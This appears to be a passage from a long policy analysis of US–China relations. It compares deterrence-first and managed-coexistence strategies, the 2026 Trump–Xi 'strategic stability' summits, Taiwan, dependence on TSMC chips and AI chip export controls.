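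Supporters of coexistence answer that even if the Chinese state could collapse, trying to bring that about would not be worth the resources. Sullivan and Campbell expected any collapse to have mainly internal causes, so the United States would gain little by spending heavily on it. Mazarr and colleagues add that calm can weaken a rigid system more than pressure does. They cite the historian Vladislav Zubok, who argues that détente encouraged Soviet leaders to hope that Western technology would save their economy, so they put off needed reforms. Meanwhile, more Soviet citizens saw how people lived in the West. But this argument is hard to apply to China, which has traded with the West for more than forty years and has become much stronger.

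A more serious difficulty is that Beijing also has to believe it cannot win. Medeiros, who worked on Asia in Barack Obama's White House, writes in *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* that Xi and Trump each think they have the upper hand, and that Chinese leaders believe their country can bear more economic pain than the United States. He considers this dangerous because one side will eventually want to test its belief. A government that expects to come out ahead also has little reason to accept limits.

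Mazarr and colleagues largely accept this. The first of their six principles for a stable rivalry is that officials on both sides accept the need to live with each other. Mazarr and colleagues think the US–China rivalry is still at an early stage, in which rivals test what they can get away with. They expect both sides to understand their limits better only after several years and probably several crises. The Cold War followed that pattern, but a crisis between the US and China could turn into the war that coexistence is supposed to prevent.

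### Why competition tends to grow

In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026), a specialist on Chinese security policy, writes that Washington largely measures success by stronger military deployments, tighter alliances, more export and investment controls, and tariffs. A government can track these without having decided what it wants from the rivalry, and it can always add more of any of them. Each addition also gives Beijing a reason to respond, and the response becomes a reason to add more. Swaine thinks the same thing happens in Beijing.

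In the trade fight of October 2025, for example, Beijing widened its restrictions on critical minerals when Washington tried to add technology controls. Both governments then began making themselves less vulnerable, in what Medeiros describes as a race. The Trump administration thinks it can end US dependence on Chinese minerals in one or two years, while most experts expect it to take at least five. China is trying to master the equipment that makes advanced chips. Each country has defensive reasons, but whichever finishes first will be freer to use its remaining leverage against the other.

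The best objection is that the rivalry has deeper causes than a missing goal. Heath and Thompson (2018) argued in *Avoiding U.S.-China Competition Is Futile* that plans to defuse the competition were unlikely to end it because they did not address its structural causes. China would still claim Taiwan, and the United States would still have allies near China's coast, even if both governments published a clear description of the relationship they wanted. The argument about missing goals also does not apply to people who want victory, such as Pottinger and Gallagher, because they already have a goal, although their critics think it is the wrong one.

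Yet Heath and Thompson also wanted to manage the rivalry, and warned that needlessly aggressive strategies would backfire. They object to the hope of ending the competition, which most supporters of coexistence do not share. Doshi, whom Mazarr and colleagues quote, avoids this problem. He thinks it matters more to set out "the possible limits of competition in a world where it continues" than to say how it will end. Limits are also easier to agree on than an end state. For example, the two governments could promise not to attack each other's power grids in peacetime without agreeing on who should lead Asia.

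### Making it safe for Beijing to wait

In 2023 Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund proposed that Washington assure Beijing it will not support Taiwan's independence or revive the old US defence treaty with the island as long as China does not use force (Taipei Times, 2023). An attack would release Washington from that promise, so China would have more to lose by attacking than its ships and soldiers.

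The two countries once had an understanding much like this. *Will China and the United States Pursue Strategic Stability?* (Swaine, 2026) describes it as a credible American One China policy in exchange for a credible Chinese preference for peaceful unification. Swaine thinks both halves have been weakening for years. He still considers a near-term war very unlikely, because Beijing is probably willing to wait a long time for unification.

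Military preparations can also make an accidental war more likely. Brookings (2022) warned that a strategy built on showing China it would lose keeps American forces at a high state of readiness, in which commanders are more likely to react under pressure than to deliberate. This is especially risky between two nuclear powers that communicate poorly.

But attempts at reassurance can go wrong too. In the 2010s Swaine helped organise a closed-door simulation, funded by the US military, in which American and Chinese teams responded to a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the dispute, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team was deeply alarmed, because it thought the carrier was now harder to attack and in an ideal position to launch combat operations.

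One exercise can show that this kind of misreading is possible, but not how common it is or whether real leaders would make the same mistake. The Chinese team's reading was also reasonable, since a navy preparing to fight might move its carrier out of easy reach. Swaine concludes that suspicion can make reassurance look like a threat, and that the danger grows when each side sees the other mainly as a competitor. Someone who favors putting deterrence first could just as easily conclude that reassurance is unreliable.

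I would be more cautious than either.

The exercise better supports the narrower lesson that a move is reassuring only if a country planning an attack would not make it. Sending the carrier back to the United States would have met that test, because the carrier would have needed weeks to return, but doing so would also have left the Philippines with less protection.

Showing that American weapons are defensive does little to reassure Beijing about Taiwan. Rivals can often ease a security dilemma by disavowing any intention to attack, but according to CSIS's *The Risks of Rushing to Denial in the Taiwan Strait*, Washington does not have that option, because even a purely defensive strategy threatens the unification that Beijing counts as a core interest. Proponents of coexistence reply that the assurance has to address Taiwan's political status rather than weapons. Beijing can more easily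 tolerate missiles that stop an invasion if it believes unification is still possible without one.

China may also take advantage of restraint. According to Brookings (2026), Beijing believes that American and Taiwanese aversion to risk lets it apply gray zone pressure with few consequences. On this view, the two governments were wrong to accept that anything short of force calls for restraint, because the pressure is meant to weaken Taiwan before a conflict. Mazarr and colleagues would answer that reassurance and firmness belong to the same strategy, and they propose clear lines against coercion alongside the assurances. Those aims are compatible, but a line against coast guard harassment will have little effect until Washington and Taipei agree on how they will respond when China crosses it.

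### What the limits would be

In 2021, Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and China scholar, proposed specific limits on US-China competition, which Mazarr and colleagues quote. Neither country would launch cyberattacks on the other's critical infrastructure. Washington would end high-level visits to Taipei, and Beijing would cut back its military exercises around Taiwan. China would stop building and arming islands in the South China Sea, and the United States and its allies would reduce their naval operations there only after it did. Within these limits, each country could compete as hard as it liked.

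Mazarr and colleagues would add political commitments. They want Washington to reject absolute victory and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. They also want both countries to give up technologies that would put the other's nuclear deterrent at risk. On AI, they propose formalizing the Biden–Xi understanding on nuclear weapons. They also propose warnings that an attack on data centres or chip factories would bring a proportional response. Once relations improve, the two countries could plan together for AI systems that escape human control.

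Supporters disagree about where to begin. Swaine would start with political assurances, move on to restraint that each side can verify, and finish with lasting agreements. In this order, each government risks little at first, and more only after the other has kept its word. Sullivan and Campbell wanted Washington to compete first and offer cooperation second. They thought American eagerness had let Beijing demand concessions in return for help on shared problems, and they would refuse to make them.

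A Cold War example that Graefrath uses fits Swaine's order fairly well. In 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same. Ten days later Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and soon afterwards they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Graefrath counts the announcement as accommodation, but Kennedy could have resumed testing if the Soviets had not held back, so it also illustrates reciprocal restraint. The missile crisis had frightened both sides, however, and that may explain much of the announcement's success.

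Supporters of agreed limits have themselves provided the strongest evidence against them. Mazarr and colleagues found that the two countries disagree on what a stable status quo would be. The United States wants to preserve most of the present arrangements over Taiwan, the South China Sea and technology, while China wants to change all three. They also write that the existing military channels often do not work and that Beijing tends to cut them off in a crisis. One reason, according to Sullivan and Campbell, is that Chinese leaders have feared a reliable channel would encourage the United States to take more risks.

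These problems prevent a general settlement for now, but the two countries could still agree on rules of conduct. The US and Soviet navies could agree on how their ships should behave near each other without agreeing about Berlin. Mazarr and colleagues therefore suggest understandings on single issues that would last a few years. Rules of conduct can prevent a collision or keep one from escalating, but they cannot stop a government that has decided on war.

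### How much military strength coexistence needs

The versions of the argument differ most over military power. Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College argued for a firm version in The National Interest's *Competitive Coexistence* (2019). He wanted American forces to hold their ground in the seas near China and accept the resulting friction, though he would not try to suppress China wholesale. He argued that China often backs down when it meets resistance. For example, after the Obama administration threatened sanctions over cyber theft, the Chinese military did much less of it for two years. That supports his claim, but it also suggests that the effect of a threat can wear off.

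Sullivan and Campbell did not count on military primacy, but they still wanted terms favourable to the United States. They proposed spending less on aircraft carriers and more on submarines, drones and missiles, and moving some forces to Southeast Asia and the Indian Ocean. Their military plan is similar to Colby's. The main difference is that they wanted crisis agreements at the same time.

*Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025), a RAND report by Mazarr and colleagues, proposes keeping the prospect of a war over Taiwan "as hazardous and uncertain as possible for China". When it came out in October 2025, some commentators took it as a sign of a change in American thinking, but The Japan Times (2025) doubted this. By July 2026 RAND's web page for the report carried a notice that it was "withdrawn for further review", with no further explanation. The notice does not show that any particular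 part was wrong, but the proposals are best read as the three authors' argument and not as a current RAND finding.

Swaine wants less American military power near China than these authors do. His *Beyond American Predominance in the Western Pacific* (2015) already argued for replacing American predominance with a stable balance. In 2026 he welcomed the Pentagon's statement that it does not seek to dominate China, but objected to its goal of a "favorable balance of power", which he thinks still implies superiority. He prefers a balance in which each country can deny the other control of the region. On Taiwan, the Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* recommends strengthening denial forces for the next several years while preparing to eventually rule out American intervention.

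Advocates of restraint go further. In late 2025 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called for a balance of power centred further from the Chinese mainland, at a distance where American forces are more likely to survive. It argued that Taiwan is not vital to that balance and that Washington should put as much effort into assuring Beijing that it need not invade as into deterring an invasion. Defense Priorities wants Washington to help American allies build their own denial defences. Neither position gives up the competition, and Cato wants the United States to keep its technological lead in key sectors.

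These differences matter most over Taiwan. A balance of mutual denial would be uneven there, because the United States would have to stop an invasion close to the Chinese coast and thousands of miles from its own. Moving American forces further back would make them safer but less able to sink an invasion fleet. Cato's version therefore depends more than the others on Beijing believing American assurances and being satisfied with them.

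### Whether current policy is accommodation

In early 2026 Medeiros accused the Trump administration of drifting toward accommodation with China. The administration had agreed to sell China Nvidia's advanced H200 chip and had removed several officials who favoured tighter technology controls. Trump had also said he wanted to negotiate arms sales to Taiwan with Beijing. Conservative defenders called the approach a "tactical détente" that would give the United States time to strengthen its military and reduce its dependence on Chinese supplies. Medeiros feared that China would make better use of the pause than the United States would.

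Graefrath also sees a president willing to accommodate China, but approves of it. In October 2026, Swaine described the same government's policy as still largely a zero-sum struggle for superior power. Their accounts differ partly because Medeiros and Graefrath give most weight to what Trump has said and the deals he has made, while Swaine gives more to military planning, alliances and technology restrictions.

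A fair test of whether a concession is coexistence or accommodation is what Washington gets in return. The October 2025 truce was reciprocal, since both countries suspended restrictions. Chip sales are closer to accommodation. In late 2025 the Cato Institute wrote of Trump's impulse to sell China advanced chips in exchange for rare earths. China had supplied those metals with fewer restrictions before April 2025, so the United States would be giving something up to regain access it used to have. But China had restricted those exports during a tariff fight that Washington escalated. Withholding weapons from Taiwan would be accommodation if Beijing did nothing to reduce the military threat to the island.

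Medeiros's criticism is therefore stronger against Trump's deals than against coexistence. He expects the calm to end in a "snapback" to much tougher competition because it settles none of the underlying conflicts, and supporters of coexistence make a similar complaint about leaders' deals that set no lasting limits. One of the triggers he suggested was a heavy Republican defeat in the November 2026 midterm elections. The Republicans lost both houses of Congress, but Trump still met Xi in Shenzhen about two weeks later, which is too soon to show that Medeiros was wrong. His worry about who gains more from a pause also applies to coexistence, because agreed limits would give China time to grow stronger.

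### The two positions compared

| Question | Deterrence-first | Managed coexistence |
|---|---|---|
| What end state should the United States seek? | Some want China to give up the contest and eventually communist rule. Others want only a China that cannot dominate Asia. | A lasting rivalry within limits, whoever governs China. |
| What balance of power does it need? | Superiority, or at least the ability to defeat an invasion of Taiwan, before it bargains. | Enough to deter aggression. Sullivan and Campbell want favourable terms, Swaine wants mutual denial, and the Cato Institute would hold a line further from China. |
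| What is reassurance for? | It can support deterrence once American strength is in place, but too much of it invites pressure. | It gives Beijing a reason to hold back, so deterrence cannot work without it. |
| What are agreements worth? | Only as much as American power can enforce. | They can prevent accidents and limit escalation even between rivals who distrust each other, but they still need power behind them. |

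## "Strategic stability": what Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026, and the test of Taiwan

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". According to Yu's *Between Beijing and Washington, how long can 'constructive strategic stability' last?* (2026), the two governments had not publicly described their relationship in the same words for years. Washington and Beijing gave different explanations of the phrase, which sounds like managed coexistence, and neither was mainly using "strategic stability" as nuclear strategists do.

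### The nuclear meaning

During the Cold War, strategic stability meant a nuclear balance in which neither side would gain by striking first and neither felt driven to build more weapons. It depended more on how many weapons would survive an attack than on how many each side had.

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in fixed silos, each with ten warheads, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. Either country could destroy all 100 of the other's missiles by firing 20 of its own, and would have 80 left. In a crisis, both would be tempted to fire first. If each missile carried only one warhead, an attacker would have to fire all 100 to destroy 50, and the victim could retaliate with the other 50. Missile submarines are even safer, because an attacker cannot reliably find them.

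Missile defences can upset this balance, since a country that struck first could perhaps shoot down the few missiles its victim had left. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* attributes much of China's nuclear build-up to worries about American missile defence and conventional weapons. Beijing has long wanted Washington to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that neither country can fully protect itself from the other's nuclear weapons. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) argues that widening gaps in perception now shape the nuclear relationship more than deliberate design does.

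The leaders said little about nuclear weapons in their May announcements. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi and received "a very positive response". But *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) notes that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the summit. In July 2024, China had broken off talks on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

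Chinese analysts use "strategic stability" much more broadly, to cover the whole US-China relationship. They do not expect the competition to end. *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, from Tracking People's Daily, quotes one Chinese writer who valued a stable period because it "wins time and space for our development".

### The May 2026 texts

A Chinese state think tank proposed "constructive strategic stability" in a paper on May 13, the day Trump arrived in Beijing, as Shi reported in the South China Morning Post. Xi presented the idea to Trump the next day. On May 15, Wang explained what Beijing meant by it in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). The White House repeated the phrase in its May 17 *Fact Sheet* (2026) and added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity".

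Wang described a relationship in which cooperation is the "mainstay", competition stays within "proper limits", policy does not swing "like a roller coaster", and neither country goes to war. He made this conditional on each country respecting the other's "core interests", which for Beijing include Taiwan, and on both abiding by the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982. In those documents the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, recognised Beijing as China's only legal government, and said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Washington has never itself taken the position that Taiwan is part of China, and it has made any reduction in arms sales conditional on Beijing using only peaceful means toward Taiwan.

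| Subject | White House fact sheet | Wang Yi's briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the relationship | "Fairness and reciprocity" | The three communiqués, and respect for each country's political system, core interests and right to development |
| Competition | Not mentioned | Acceptable within "proper limits", but not as a zero-sum game |
| Taiwan | Not mentioned | "The most important issue", which could lead to "clashes and even conflicts" |
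| Trade | Boards of Trade and Investment as the "cornerstone", 200 Boeing aircraft, and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods | The same two boards, farm market access and reciprocal tariff cuts, with no purchase figures |
| Rare earths | China "will address" American concerns about shortages | Not mentioned |

The Board of Trade covers only "non-sensitive goods". Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that this excludes advanced chips, AI, export controls and Taiwan. Liu thinks the boards are meant to keep trade and investment disputes from becoming crises, a more modest purpose than that of earlier US–China dialogues.

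The leaders pledged strategic stability again in Washington in September and extended the trade truce into 2027, according to Open Magazine's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that they left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved. In Shenzhen in November they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. By then Xi had adopted the American wording and added "respect" to it, speaking of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The addition matters because Wang had used "respect" in May to introduce China's core interests.

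### The dispute over the phrase

Liu calls the outcome of the May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity". Trump could advertise deals to American voters before the midterm elections, while Xi could tell a Chinese audience that an American president had accepted Beijing's description of the relationship. Neither had to concede anything important. In Liu's view, Washington wanted economic calm and Beijing wanted American caution, especially over Taiwan.

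The ambiguity of "strategic stability" works well as long as neither government has to apply the phrase to a particular act. When Washington sells missiles to Taiwan, Beijing can sincerely believe that the agreement has been broken, and Washington can believe the same when Chinese ships surround the island for an exercise. The agreement may then make the quarrel worse, because a government that feels cheated has more reason to retaliate than one that was never promised anything.

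In ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop 'Constructive Strategic Stability')*, a contributor who once interpreted for Chinese delegations expects Chinese officials and state media to use the phrase against Washington, calling any unwelcome American act "destabilizing" and saying it violates a consensus. The essay praises Trump for implying that America can live with China, and objects only to doing so in Beijing's vocabulary.

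The essay's evidence comes from two earlier slogans. In 1997 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced a "constructive strategic partnership". A high-level Chinese delegation then toured the United States to find out what it meant but went home without an answer, and the slogan fell out of use. In 2013 Xi proposed a "new model of great power relations", which the Obama administration rejected as vague and easy to manipulate. But these cases are better evidence that such slogans fade than that they trap anyone. The essay itself predicts that the new slogan won't last long.

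*Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes how the trap might work. Beijing could say that an arms sale to Taiwan had disrupted the "political consensus" reached in May, and use that to justify retaliation. This is plausible, but Beijing ended the nuclear talks over arms sales in 2024 without needing the phrase. The phrase gives China a better argument for retaliation it was already willing to carry out, and may help persuade third countries that want the two powers to get along.

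Harding also thinks the White House protected itself by adding "fairness and reciprocity", which made its endorsement of the relationship conditional on American interests benefiting. Beijing's endorsement is just as conditional, since Wang expected both countries to respect each other's core interests. If either government can decide for itself that the conditions have failed, these endorsements will not restrain either of them much.

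Swaine, whose staged plan for restraint is part of the case for coexistence, wants the two governments to give the phrase practical content. Sun and Zhang (2026), two Beijing-based scholars, similarly expect in *Building a Relationship Based on Strategic Stability* that the idea will take hold only if the two countries improve their crisis management and keep producing practical results. The action plan agreed in Shenzhen gives the governments an opportunity to do this. If it contains rules that an outsider could check, such as how close ships and aircraft may come to each other, it will answer much of the ChinaFile objection, because Beijing would find it harder to call anything it likes a violation. A plan that lists only further meetings and purchases will leave each government free to define the phrase as it wants.

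Even a good plan would depend heavily on Trump and Xi. *Trump and Xi Are Angling for Three Years of Stability* (Ma, 2026) describes a "principal to principal" model in which the leaders settle the hardest questions themselves. Ma thinks this could prevent needless collisions, but worries about Trump's tendency "to be persuaded by the last person he talks to". He also warns that the model needs both leaders to be strong at home, and names the midterm elections as a near-term risk. Republicans have since lost those elections, but the warning has not been fully tested because the new Congress does not sit until January 2027.

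### Which position US policy follows

The first aim of the White House's 2025 National Security Strategy, quoted in the ChinaFile essay, is for America to remain "the world's strongest, richest, most powerful, and most successful country for decades". The White House hoped to deter a conflict over Taiwan by preserving "military overmatch", meaning clearly stronger forces. But the strategy also calls for a fair and reciprocal economic relationship with China, limited to non-sensitive trade. The words that the White House added to Xi's phrase in May therefore repeated its own policy from five months earlier.

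In its January 2026 defence strategy, the Pentagon set the more limited goal of a balance of power that would allow everyone in the region a "decent peace", on terms that favour Americans but that China could also accept. It planned to achieve this through the denial defence along the First Island Chain. According to *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, an article in Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs, the strategy also stressed strategic stability, months before Xi offered Trump his version. Froman (2026), in *Beyond Taiwan, a 'Decent Peace' at the Trump-Xi Summit*, applied the phrase "decent peace" to the May meeting, although the title excludes Taiwan, the most likely cause of a war.

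Bessent put the economic side of the policy most clearly on November 10, 2026, when he told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple". De-risking means no longer depending on China for goods that Beijing could withhold while still trading in the rest, whereas decoupling would end most trade. Bessent said the two countries had agreed to identify $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction for lower tariffs, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also mentioned the new dialogue on AI and said he wanted the United States to "produce more of what we consume".

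The policy has elements of both positions. Its goal of remaining the strongest country fits deterrence-first, as does the Pentagon's plan, in which military strength comes first and good terms follow. The frequent summits, the standing boards and the acceptance of Communist Party rule fit managed coexistence. Unlike the proposals of Swaine or of Mazarr and colleagues, the policy lacks agreed limits on what each country may do to the other. The trade truce limits tariffs and export restrictions, but nothing published from the three meetings sets comparable limits on military pressure around Taiwan.

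Liu's description, "managed rivalry through bilateral bargaining", therefore fits better than either label, though it leaves open what happens when the bargaining stops. *The False Promise of U.S.-China Stability* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) calls the present relationship a stalemate of "mutually assured disruption", in which each country could badly damage the other's economy, and argues that what matters is which country uses the pause better. By that standard, de-risking is a way to leave the stalemate, because if both countries succeed at it, each will have less reason to fear the other's retaliation.

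Congress is more sympathetic to deterrence-first than the president is. The ChinaFile essay calls the word coexistence "taboo on Capitol Hill". Congress also has some power to keep the policy in place, because the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to supplying the island with defensive weapons, though a president can still delay a sale for months or years. The Democrats who take over both houses in January could push in either direction. Medeiros suggested before the election that they might adopt a tough line on China to criticise Trump. But the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites polling by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs showing that Republican and Democratic voters increasingly disagree about China, which would make a single tough line harder to maintain.

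### How much Washington agrees on China

People who describe US policy toward China as settled often say a bipartisan consensus emerged around 2017. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, tested whether it existed. In December 2022 they surveyed about 1,270 foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public. The experts included think tank researchers, academics and 255 policymakers who had served under George W. Bush, Obama or Trump in his first term.

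Respondents rated how far China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building ports, railways and pipelines abroad, threatened American interests, on a scale from 0 to 6. Policymakers rated the threat 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than the other groups did, whose averages were close to neutral. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in every group, by only 0.28 points among the public but by 1.05 among policymakers, where a bipartisan consensus ought to be strongest. Security specialists at think tanks were about half a point more worried than their colleagues, while East Asia specialists were 0.3 to 0.4 points less worried than other experts.

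Lin and Ralston also ran an experiment in which respondents, before giving their ratings, read that Wang Yi had played down concerns about the initiative in Africa. Some read nothing more, while others read one of three reasons: that China was forgiving or restructuring African debt, that everyone including the United States could gain, or that China was only doing what America does and deserved fair treatment. The message about debt relief, which costs China money, lowered the threat rating among think tank researchers by half a point. The appeal to mutual gains lowered it by about as much among Republican experts, security specialists and East Asia specialists. The appeal to fairness raised it by about 0.23 points among policymakers and the public. None of the messages reassured policymakers as a group.

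The backlash may not extend to the "fairness and reciprocity" that the two countries have now agreed on as the basis of their relationship. In the experiment, Wang also complained of "hypocritical criticisms and double-standards", so respondents may have been reacting to that accusation rather than to the idea of fairness. This time, American officials also proposed the word themselves, and they mean something different by it.

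The study is good evidence that American experts disagreed about how threatening one Chinese programme was, but weaker evidence about the rivalry as a whole. Experts who disagree about ports in Africa may still agree about missiles near Taiwan, and two people can both favour competing with China even if one rates a threat a 3 and the other a 5. The survey is also four years old and includes no officials from the Biden or second Trump administrations. Still, it helps explain how Trump could soften the policy so quickly. If most experts outside government were near neutral, he had less opposition to overcome than talk of a consensus suggested.

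### Taiwan as the hard case

The two readings of strategic stability differ most on Taiwan. Wang said in May that the whole relationship depends on how Washington handles the island. According to Templeman (2026), the Communist Party has always seen Taiwan mainly as a question of sovereignty and the regime's legitimacy. American reasons for supporting Taiwan are more varied, including its location, economy and democracy. Sacks (2026), in *Paint it black*, expects that a successful Chinese attack would destroy the confidence of American allies, and that some would move closer to Beijing while others might build their own nuclear weapons.

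Trump's statements on Taiwan have moved closer to Beijing's position. After the May summit he said he would not tell Xi whether the United States would fight for Taiwan, and suggested that the island's president, Lai Ching-te, wanted independence. He called a pending arms package for Taiwan, worth about $14 billion, "a very good negotiating chip" and said he was "holding that in abeyance, and it depends on China". Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed arms sales to Taiwan, although Ronald Reagan had assured Taiwan in 1982 that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about them.

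In Shenzhen, according to Xinhua, Xi asked the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) reports that Taiwan's government had said hours earlier that the island was not the focus of the talks. American officials have said for decades that they do not support independence, so Trump's statement changed less than it might seem to. Beijing would gain more if Washington said it opposes independence, because that would suggest Washington had taken a side on how the dispute should end.

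Harding argued in June that American policy had not changed, since the secretaries of state and war, the trade representative and the ambassador to China had all said so. He proposed judging the administration by its actions, and wrote that delaying an arms sale as part of a negotiation with China would be a real change. Trump's own explanation, that he is holding a sale back and that the outcome depends on China, matches the change Harding warned about and weakens his conclusion. The acting navy secretary said instead that the sale was held back to keep munitions for the war with Iran, but Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, denied any connection.

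In *A False Sense of U.S.-China Security* (Reagan Institute), Cooper argues against the present approach but accepts that it probably makes a war less likely for the next few years. Xi cannot predict what Trump would do, has a party congress to manage in 2027 and has purged many of his senior officers. He may also hope that delayed arms sales will leave Taiwan weaker, and that its 2028 election will bring in a president friendlier to Beijing.

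Washington can encourage Beijing to put off invading Taiwan by promising not to support independence, which leaves the island as hard to invade as before. It can also let Taiwan's defences fall behind, which gives Beijing a reason to wait because the island will be easier to take later. The difference matters for the argument about coexistence because both approaches bring calm now, but only the promise is still likely to do so in five years.

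Cooper identifies two further risks. The first is that calm between Washington and Beijing may encourage China to press harder on Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines, expecting the United States to stay quiet to protect the relationship. Ryan Hass of Brookings expected the same, and Semafor quotes his warning that Trump's sympathy for Xi's view of Taiwan will "elevate — not lower — the risk of confrontation". The second risk is delay, because the danger will grow as the 2028 election approaches. Cooper would therefore rather accept some tension with Beijing now, while Xi has reasons to be careful. If Xi is that constrained, Washington could probably deliver the weapons without losing the truce.

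Swaine puts less weight on such windows, because he doubts that Beijing would change a long-term strategy for a temporary military advantage. He gives the example of the Iran war, which used up many of America's precision weapons but also showed that American forces can largely overcome Russian- and Chinese-designed defences. A Chinese planner could see the war as evidence of either American weakness or American strength.

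Washington and Beijing also cannot settle the question of Taiwan alone. In May, Taiwan's opposition-controlled parliament approved $25 billion for American weapons, after Lai's government had asked for nearly $40 billion, including arms made in Taiwan. As Taiwan Insight's *After Beijing* (2026) puts it, Washington "cannot manufacture Taiwanese consent", and Beijing cannot decide how Taiwanese voters will respond to its rewards and threats. FPRI's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) says the summits, and visits by Taiwanese opposition politicians to both capitals, have produced "unstrategic ambiguity". The older American policy of strategic ambiguity, under which Washington did not say whether it would fight, was meant to deter both an invasion and a declaration of independence. Doubt about whether Washington would even sell weapons does much less to deter an invasion.

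### Whether the chip factories restrain either side

Some people call the TSMC factories that make most leading AI chips a "silicon shield", because a war would probably shut them down and both powers would suffer. Others argue that American export controls have weakened the shield, because China has less to lose if the factories shut down when it cannot buy the best chips anyway.

The second argument is logically sound, but the effect it describes is probably small. In the earlier illustration, attacking was worth 10 to Beijing (a 50 percent chance of a prize worth 100, minus 40 in losses) and waiting was worth 20. Suppose 4 of the 40 came from losing access to advanced AI chips. Under a complete ban, China would already have lost that access, so the losses from war would fall to 36. Attacking would then be worth 14, and Beijing would still wait. The ban could change the decision only if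 the two options were already close in value.

Controls can also make an attack less attractive by slowing the Chinese military's use of AI, as they are meant to. If that reduced the chance of a successful invasion from 50 to 46 percent, the value of attacking would return to 10 and the two effects would cancel out. Nobody outside China's leadership knows the real numbers. But an argument is incomplete if it includes only the reduction in what China would lose in a war, and not the reduction in its chance of success.

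The controls are not a complete ban either. Washington has agreed to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip that TSMC makes, and Chinese manufacturers buy large quantities of ordinary Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and machinery. Losing those would hurt China whether or not it could buy the best AI chips.

A stronger version of the argument is that a war that closed TSMC's factories would set back American AI more than Chinese AI. American AI companies depend on TSMC for nearly all their best chips, while Huawei relies increasingly on factories in mainland China. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a permanent military advantage from AI, they might see this setback as a benefit of war. Even then, the chips already in American data centres would keep running, and China would still need years to catch up.

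The opposite claim, that dependence restrains both sides, has wider support. Toda Peace Institute's *China–US Relations After Trump's Beijing Visit* (2026) uses the term "Mutually Assured Economic Destruction", by analogy with nuclear retaliation. USCNPM's *After Beijing, the Real Deal is Restraint* argues that entanglement now produces caution rather than the friendship people expected from trade in the 1990s. The October 2025 truce supports this claim, since both governments backed down once they saw how much damage chip and mineral restrictions could do.

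But a government may back down over tariffs and still fight over territory. If Templeman is right that Beijing sees Taiwan chiefly as a matter of sovereignty and legitimacy, TSMC's factories matter to its decision mainly because they add to the harm China would suffer from invading, and they are very unlikely to be a reason to invade. Their production depends on foreign machines, materials and engineers, so seizing the buildings would not secure the output. In 1941, by contrast, Japan could hope to seize wells in the Dutch East Indies to replace the oil America had cut off.

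Dependence on Taiwan's chips would restrain Beijing least in a blockade, because Beijing would not have to shut the factories. It could stop and inspect ships but let chip shipments through, and threaten to block those shipments if Washington intervened. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* argues that American credibility now rests partly on willingness to bear the costs of a long effort to break a blockade. The more American companies need the chips, the higher those costs are, and the more Beijing could gain from a threat that stops short of war.

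The restraint is also likely to weaken with time. Yu thinks China is using the present calm to build technological self-reliance, and Bessent's de-risking has a similar purpose. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. As each country finds other suppliers, Beijing would lose less by attacking Taiwan and Washington would lose less by abandoning it, although the United States would also be harder to blackmail. Taiwan's safety would then depend more on its own defences and on what Beijing believes about the island's political future.

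## Export controls on AI chips: denial, delay or bargaining

Since 2022, the United States has limited which AI chips companies may sell to China. The limits also apply to most advanced chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American software and tools to make them. People who prioritize deterring China and people who prefer to settle terms with it can both support these controls, but for different purposes. A control designed for one purpose often serves another badly.

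### Four purposes of a chip control

Washington can use export controls to deny China a military capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules, described the chips it restricted in 2022 and 2023 as "critical for military advantage". Denial is hard because armed forces can do a lot with few chips. A control that stops nine chips in ten may still fail if a few thousand chips are enough to pick out targets in satellite images.

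Export controls can also preserve a US lead for a time. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, wrote that the December 2024 rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. Controls can still delay China despite some smuggling, since 20,000 smuggled chips make little difference when the two countries are competing with millions. But the value of the lead depends on what the United States does with it before China catches up.

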